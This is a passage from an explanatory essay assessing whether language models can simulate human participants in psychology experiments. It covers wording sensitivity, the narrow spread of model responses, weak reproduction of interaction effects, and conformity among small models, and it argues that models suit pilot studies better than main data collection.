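| CENTAUR | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

Changing "shame" to "shave" raised people's average rating from −2.94 to 0.48, but raised GPT-4o mini's only from −3.90 to −3.82. Training on millions of human responses gave CENTAUR almost no advantage over its base model.

Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise to similar wording rather than similar meaning. Their results show this for the models and scenarios they tested, but the general claim is too strong. Chen and colleagues' small models responded to a description that shared no words with the answer, which requires some grasp of meaning. Some of Schröder and colleagues' edited scenarios are bizarre (one involves an elderly mosquito), so a model might treat an edit as a typing error, although the instructions said that surprising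 words weren't mistakes. Newer models may handle such edits better. Even so, a near-perfect correlation on published materials didn't predict how well the models would match people on slightly different ones.

Averages can also hide a lack of variety. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) reports that models often fail to capture the diversity of human responses. In Wu and Dreher's whistleblower study, making the invented respondents about 16 years older would have changed the models' average ratings by at most 0.22 points on a six-point scale. Wu and Dreher also cite a comparison of 156 experiments in which models often exaggerated effect sizes and reproduced main effects more reliably than interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. The weaker results on interactions are a serious limitation for research on social influence, which is largely about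 when an effect grows, shrinks or disappears.

Lin opposes replacing people with models but supports using models as simulators if researchers check the results against human data. Schröder and colleagues would allow models in brainstorming and pilot tests, but not as a source of the main data. They cite a dilemma raised by Harding and others that if researchers need human responses to check a simulation's accuracy, they could just use those responses. The dilemma is less troubling for a pilot study, where a model might help choose 20 promising scenarios out of 1,000 before people rate them. A poor choice wastes some effort, but the final results still come from people.

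Research on the models themselves doesn't require them to behave like people. In the smallest models that Soffer and colleagues tested, one correct peer didn't reduce conformity, whereas one ally greatly reduced it among the students in Asch's experiments. A psychologist who relied on those models would wrongly conclude that one ally doesn't help people resist a group. But the result is still useful to an engineer who builds teams of small models, because it shows that one correct agent may not be enough to stop the others from spreading a mistake.
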